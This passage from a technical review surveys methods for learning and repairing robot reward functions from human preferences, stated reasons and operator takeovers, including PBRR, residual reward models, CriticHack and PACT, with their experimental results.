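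These policies did poorly. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so their volleys repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

The researchers argue that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips probably show many lost points and few points won. A reward model trained on labels for these clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about scoring.

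In the researchers' normal procedure, the labelling rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps so far. Each doubling of practice therefore gets the same number of labels. For example, the robot gets as many between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. This gives it a reasonable reward early on and keeps some labels for behaviour that appears later. Human contractors didn't follow the schedule exactly, and the researchers blame one contractor's departures from it for the irregular progress on the Hopper task.

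In *B-Pref*, shifting labels towards the start or the end of training made little difference. Having some late labels therefore seems to matter more than the exact number. Late labels are not always enough, since Tien and colleagues' extra comparisons failed to fix their policies. However, labelling a planner's own episodes worked well on the drawer task.

New labels can correct only the errors the labeller notices. If the robot's hand hides the ball from the camera without grasping it, a new clip of this behaviour will look like another good grasp.

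### Repairing a reward that already exists

Labels may go further if they don't have to teach the whole task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which starts from a reward that an engineer wrote by hand and learns a correction to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $g_t$ is a neural network's correction after round $t$ of repair. It starts at zero. Each round has three steps:

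1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. Ask people to compare its rollouts with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations.
3. Refit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

If the trained policy has found a loophole, step 2 places it next to more ordinary behaviour, and the person can reject it.

The correction minimises the usual preference loss plus two penalties. Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly and $D^-$ the pairs that it ranks wrongly. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction to rollout $\tau$, the loss is

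$$L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Suppose a hand-written reward for setting a table depends mainly on speed. It gives 10 to a rollout that slams the plates down and 6 to a slower one from the reference policy. The person prefers the slower rollout, so the correction has to shift the difference between the scores by more than 4, either by raising the slower rollout's score or by lowering the faster one's. The last term penalizes raising the slower rollout's score, so the correction mostly lowers the faster one's. Without the two penalties, the repaired reward scored the reference policy's mediocre actions too highly, and training became less stable.

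This design suits hand-written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. The penalties shrink each round, so the correction can eventually fix other errors too.

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated problems known for reward hacking, and a program supplied the preferences. In one, the hand-written reward increases with the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody can merge. The others involve insulin doses, pandemic lockdowns and a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes.

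Over three runs on each of four problems, PBRR's final results matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policy on all four. After two rounds of repair, it was already well ahead on every problem except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. PBRR doesn't need a good reference policy. It still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy started with random weights.

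None of the four problems involves a physical robot. A repaired reward can also still be exploited. When the researchers trained for longer on the final reward, results on traffic and lockdowns stayed the same or improved, but results on insulin eventually got worse.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, applied a similar idea to robot arms and walking robots. Their reward is

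$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^0$ is a *prior reward*, available before training, and $r'$ is a *residual* learned from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tried three kinds of prior reward: simple distances, such as from the gripper to an object; a formula written in code by GPT-5; and a reward inferred from demonstrations.

The method rescales the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limits the residual, which corrects the prior, to between −1 and 1. This limit keeps the residual from overwhelming the prior, but it also limits which errors the residual can fix. If the prior scores a bad step more than 2 points above a good one, no residual can reverse their order.

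Within that limit, the residual can correct large errors in the prior. In one test, the researchers reversed the prior's sign, so it rewarded the opposite of what they wanted, and the robot still reached a 100% success rate. The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, so it could learn that low values accompany preferred behaviour.

A sensible prior also helped when labels were wrong, as this table of success rates at pressing a simulated button shows:

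| Reward | Random answers with Bradley–Terry odds | 10% of labels reversed | 15% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Distance prior plus residual | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's prior plus residual | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations plus residual | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

(The first column of results builds on PEBBLE and the other two on a different algorithm, so the fair comparisons are within columns.)

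Five volunteers then gave 400 labels for opening a simulated window, and the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. But the screen also showed each clip's total reward as a rough guide. The volunteers may have relied on that number, which makes the test weaker evidence about human judgement.

Cao and colleagues also ran policies on a real Franka arm after training them in simulation with synthetic labels. On a task of picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the policy with a prior succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. The prior rewarded the gripper for approaching the block, which probably helped the arm discover grasping. On a pushing task, which PEBBLE had also learned by then, the policy with a prior succeeded 95% of the time and PEBBLE's 90%.

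Distance to a block is an incomplete reward, but it encourages roughly the right behaviour. In the traffic problem and the three others, the hand-written reward leads training towards harmful behaviour, and the residual method did worse than PBRR. The residual method selected pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, whereas PBRR always had a reference policy to compare against. Adding PBRR's loss to the residual method let it match PBRR only on traffic, so the choice of comparisons matters as well as the loss.

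### Reasons that separate causes from coincidences

A person may prefer one of a robot's routes overall but dislike how close it came to a group of people. *PREDILECT* (2024) uses this example to argue for letting people comment on their choices. Without those comments, a reward model could treat the close pass as something the person liked.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use annotators' stated reasons to decide which features should explain a choice. Suppose an annotator always prefers a robot to pick up the large box, and in every recording the large box is red and the small one blue. The labels alone fit a preference for red boxes as well as a preference for large ones, but the comment "because the box is larger" identifies size as the reason.

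Their method represents trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, or vectors. A trainable network turns a trajectory into $\phi$, and a fixed language model turns the task description into $\theta$ and the reason into $\psi$. The reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

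This also splits the reward, into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to $r_{\parallel}$ alone and adds a penalty for any difference in $r_{\perp}$:

$$\big(r_{\perp}(\tau_A) - r_{\perp}(\tau_B)\big)^2$$

Suppose the large red box gets 1.5 for $r_\parallel$ and 0.8 for $r_\perp$, and the small blue box gets 0.5 and 0.2. An ordinary loss would use the total difference of 1.6, regardless of which part it came from. The new loss widens the 1.0 difference in $r_\parallel$, which the reason explains, and shrinks the 0.6 difference in $r_\perp$. Another term stops the network from putting the entire reward into $r_\parallel$.

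In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still preferred the correct trajectory:

| Reward model | Pick, simulator readings | Place, simulator readings | Pick, camera images | Push, camera images |
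|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% | 17% | 61% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% | 17% | 67% |
| Two tasks, extra loss that ranks clips by the reason | 62% | 80% | 29% | 81% |
| Two tasks, split reward | 82% | 94% | 71% | 99% |

All these reward models were at least 83% accurate before the swap. An accuracy of 17% is far below chance, so the camera-based model trained without reasons was mostly relying on colour. Adding another loss for the reason helped much less than splitting the reward, probably because the network could still use colour to predict the preference.

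Annotators might not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons, accuracy on the picking task with simulator readings was still 78%. Training on 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy to 87%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a fixed phrase.

The strict penalty works best when the stated reason is almost the only difference between the two trajectories. Hwang and colleagues also have a looser version, which only encourages the reason to explain more of the preference than everything else does. They tested both on two pushing tasks with several possible reasons, where the background colour happened to match the preferred behaviour. After they swapped the backgrounds, the looser version was 79% and 90% accurate, compared with 23% and 11% for an ordinary reward model.

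However, a program that always had access to the true reward wrote all the reasons. In the cube tasks, even the task description named the larger cube. A person might give a vague or wrong reason, and the method would then tie the reward to the wrong feature more firmly than a preference without a reason would.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict both which of two simulated off-road drives a person would prefer and their reasons. Annotators compared 350 pairs of drives, choosing the better one in each pair and ticking reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The researchers then added the network's reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to a hand-written reward for reaching the goal.

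They also tried a form of regularisation that needs no extra labels. It penalises the reward model for giving large rewards and for changing them sharply from one step to the next. Three annotators later compared rollouts without knowing which policy had produced them:

| Training of the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
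|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences clearly improved results, but regularisation did at least as well without asking people for more information. Some of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from regularising a network that has only 350 comparisons to learn from, rather than from teaching it why people chose as they did. Nayak and colleagues didn't deliberately break a coincidental correlation, as the colour swap does, so their experiment can't separate these two effects.

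Choosing comparisons more carefully can also help separate what causes success from what only coincides with it. In the grid task where an agent carries a glass of water, a recording of the agent stopping in the wrong place shows that the water can be still when the agent has failed. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm, IMPEC, that looks for such informative recordings by picking the one whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights. A person then places that recording in a sorted list, and each placement implies a comparison with every other recording in the list.

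On a version of the task with lava to avoid, this raised the average true reward from 8.7 to 17.7 over five runs. Every method did badly on a task that required finding the right door. The researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and they kept labelling errors rare. A wrong answer could do more harm here than usual, because it misplaces a recording relative to many others.

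IMPEC can't help when the cause and the coincidence appear together in every recording, but a stated reason can if the person knows the reason and gives it honestly. Torne and colleagues' comparisons on named criteria add similar information, but they give a separate verdict on each criterion rather than an explanation of one verdict.

### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

Robometer gives the robot credit even for opening the wrong drawer. *CriticHack* removes this credit by changing the images that Robometer scores:

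1. The simulated robot finishes its attempt.
2. The program copies the final state of the scene and the states behind the other frames that Robometer scores.
3. In the copies, it returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position.
4. It renders the frames again and gives them to the same reward model.

If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers as they were at the start, but if it opened the middle drawer, the frames still show its success. The added information is which objects the instruction names and where the other objects started, so nobody has to label any attempts.

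The researchers tried this on the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. With the re-rendered frames, all three training runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

On the drawer task, the repaired reward did about as well as the simulator's true reward:

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures | Change in all attempts that opened the upper drawer further |
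|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +15.7 points |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The improvement carried over to the physical Franka arm. In 120 trials, policies trained on re-rendered frames opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. Their success rates were nearly the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%. The researchers tested the policies trained on re-rendered frames after the others instead of mixing the trials, so conditions may have differed, but the simulated results also showed an improvement.

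Rendering the final state again without moving anything did not help, so the benefit comes from putting the objects back. Two simpler repairs also failed. Giving zero reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved denied reward to many successful attempts, because the arm often nudged another drawer on its way. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer still left failures in which the robot moved the wrong object ranked above successes.

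The method needs a simulator because it scores a scene that never happened. The program has to track the position of every object at each moment, move some of them, and produce a realistic picture with the arm unchanged. A camera in a real kitchen can't provide that picture because it records only what happened, such as the arm pulling out a particular drawer. Engineers can still use the method for a physical robot by training the policy in simulation first, as here.

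Putting objects back also erases evidence of damage. If the arm knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the new frames show the glass upright, and nothing in them would lower the reward model's score. The method removes the reward for moving other objects but adds no penalty for it. It also does not address rough handling of the object named in the instruction.

### How a takeover becomes a preference

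When a physical robot practises, a person often stands by to stop it from doing damage. She can take over and steer the arm with a 3D mouse, a hand-held controller that moves in all directions. HIL-SERL, an established method, stores these corrections with the robot's own steps and trains on both.

A takeover also reveals a preference. When the policy proposes action $a^{\pi}$ at state $s$ and the person carries out $a^{h}$ instead, the program can record that she preferred $a^{h}$ to $a^{\pi}$. The robot doesn't have to carry out the rejected action, which avoids the usual difficulty of collecting such pairs.

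Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use these pairs to adjust the policy directly. If $\tilde a$ is the action that the current policy would take in state $s$, training minimises

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\|\tilde a - a^{h}\| - \|\tilde a - a^{\pi}\|\big)$$

alongside the usual reinforcement learning loss. This moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the one she rejected. A small network sets the weight $\beta(s)$. In states where a takeover occurred, its training target is

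$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a^{h}) - Q(s,\tilde a)\big)$$

and elsewhere the target is zero. The person's influence therefore falls once the policy has found an action with a higher estimated value than hers.

One of the tasks is to press a bell from above. If the arm comes in from the side, it may tip the bell over, so the operator has to watch the direction of approach as well as whether the bell rings. Policies trained without the preference information often moved sideways close to the bell. The table shows success rates on a real Franka arm running without human help. SILRI is an earlier method that imitates human corrections.

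| Task | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's advantage over SILRI on the sandbag task appears mainly when corrections are crude. Mo and colleagues repeated the training with an operator who steered the arm away from danger but not toward the goal. SILRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. A robot that imitates such corrections learns to retreat, whereas one that treats them as preferences learns only that retreating was better than what it was about to do.

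Preferences alone were not enough. Success at pressing the bell dropped to 34% without reinforcement learning on the task reward. A separate classifier provided that reward by judging whether the task was complete, and the takeovers did not correct it.

### Giving less credit to mistakes before a rescue

An operator's rescue can also make a robot's mistake look good. Suppose an arm grips a peg badly, and the operator takes over and completes the assembly. The attempt earns a reward for success, and the value estimates credit some of that reward to the bad grip.

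*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method for correcting these estimates. PACT first trains a small network on 20 successful demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed. After an attempt that a person rescued, PACT looks for a drop in progress before the takeover. It marks the segment from that drop, at time $t_a$, until progress recovers or the person steps in, at time $t_r$.

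It then checks whether the value network $Q$ agrees with the person at the moment of the takeover:

$$A = \max\big(Q(s,a^{\pi}) - Q(s,a^{h}),\,0\big)$$

If the network values the robot's action more highly, PACT lowers the training target for each step $t$ in the marked segment by

$$A\,\exp\left(-3\,\frac{t_r - t}{t_r - t_a}\right)$$

For example, if the network scores the robot's action 0.8 and the person's 0.6, $A$ is 0.2. The target falls by 0.2 at the end of the segment but by only 0.01 at the beginning, when the robot may not yet have made a mistake. As in OHP-RL, another loss pulls the policy towards the person's action.

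The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, from pressing down a toaster's handle to moving a part between pegs:

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Steps under human control during training | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

The gain was largest on the peg task, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 60% without the correction to the value estimates, compared with 90% with it.

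The correction is approximate. On the marked segments, HIL-SERL's estimates averaged 0.02 to 0.11 above the reward that the attempts earned, and PACT's averaged 0.04 to 0.15 below it. The earned reward includes successes that the operator produced, so PACT's lower estimates don't necessarily mean it overcorrected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better at reducing overestimates than at setting exact values, and that the progress network can mark the wrong segment when a task involves repeated motions.

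### Updating the reward model while the robot practises

OHP-RL and PACT change the policy and its value estimates but do not change the source of the task reward. If the reward comes from a faulty reward model, the operator may have to keep correcting behaviour that the model keeps rewarding.

In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a Franka arm practised closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube, with RoboReward supplying the reward. The reward model did not reliably distinguish near-successes from real ones, so the operator had to keep intervening, and the success rate didn't improve reliably. With the paper's own success detector, interventions became less frequent and the success rate rose steadily.

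*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) uses human interventions to update the reward model itself. The method starts with a vision-language reward model and freezes most of it to preserve its general knowledge. As the robot practises, the program turns occasional interventions into frequent training signals and makes small updates to the rest of the model, while the policy trains on the updated reward.

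Across six real tasks, this reduced human effort by 28.0%. It also cut the loss of performance under changed conditions by 47.6%, so a 20-point drop would become about 10.5 points. These results suggest that a few corrections can adapt a general reward model to a particular robot and room. But an ill-judged takeover could have wider effects than in PACT, because changing the reward model affects how it scores later attempts.

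### What the operator has to do

An operator correcting a robot as it moves has to recognise a bad grip or a dangerous approach before the arm makes contact, and then steer it well enough to recover, whereas someone labelling recordings can pause and replay them. *BEE* (2026) describes human corrections as valuable but scarce, because every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears the hardware, and because a robot can explore only so much on its own when rewards are rare and it chooses whole sequences of movements at once. To make fuller use of each correction, its method learns a separate model of how people change the robot's proposed actions. It needed the fewest interventions of the methods compared on three real tasks.

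PACT still requires considerable steering. Multiplying the training time for each of its five tasks by the share of steps under human control gives an average of roughly 24 minutes per task, compared with 40 for HIL-SERL. The operator also has to watch the arm for the rest of the hour.

When the operator takes over affects the labels as well as safety. PACT stores a preference only for the first step of each takeover. If the operator reacts late, the recorded pair may cover the recovery from a mistake but not the action that caused it. If she takes over too early, she may mark a good motion as the worse one.

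An operator in the room can hear a plate land hard, but an annotator watching silent video can't. For the robot to learn from these hard landings, the operator has to notice every one, and she hears each only after the plate has landed. She can prevent the next one by taking control of the robot, but only if she can tell from the arm's motion that it is coming.
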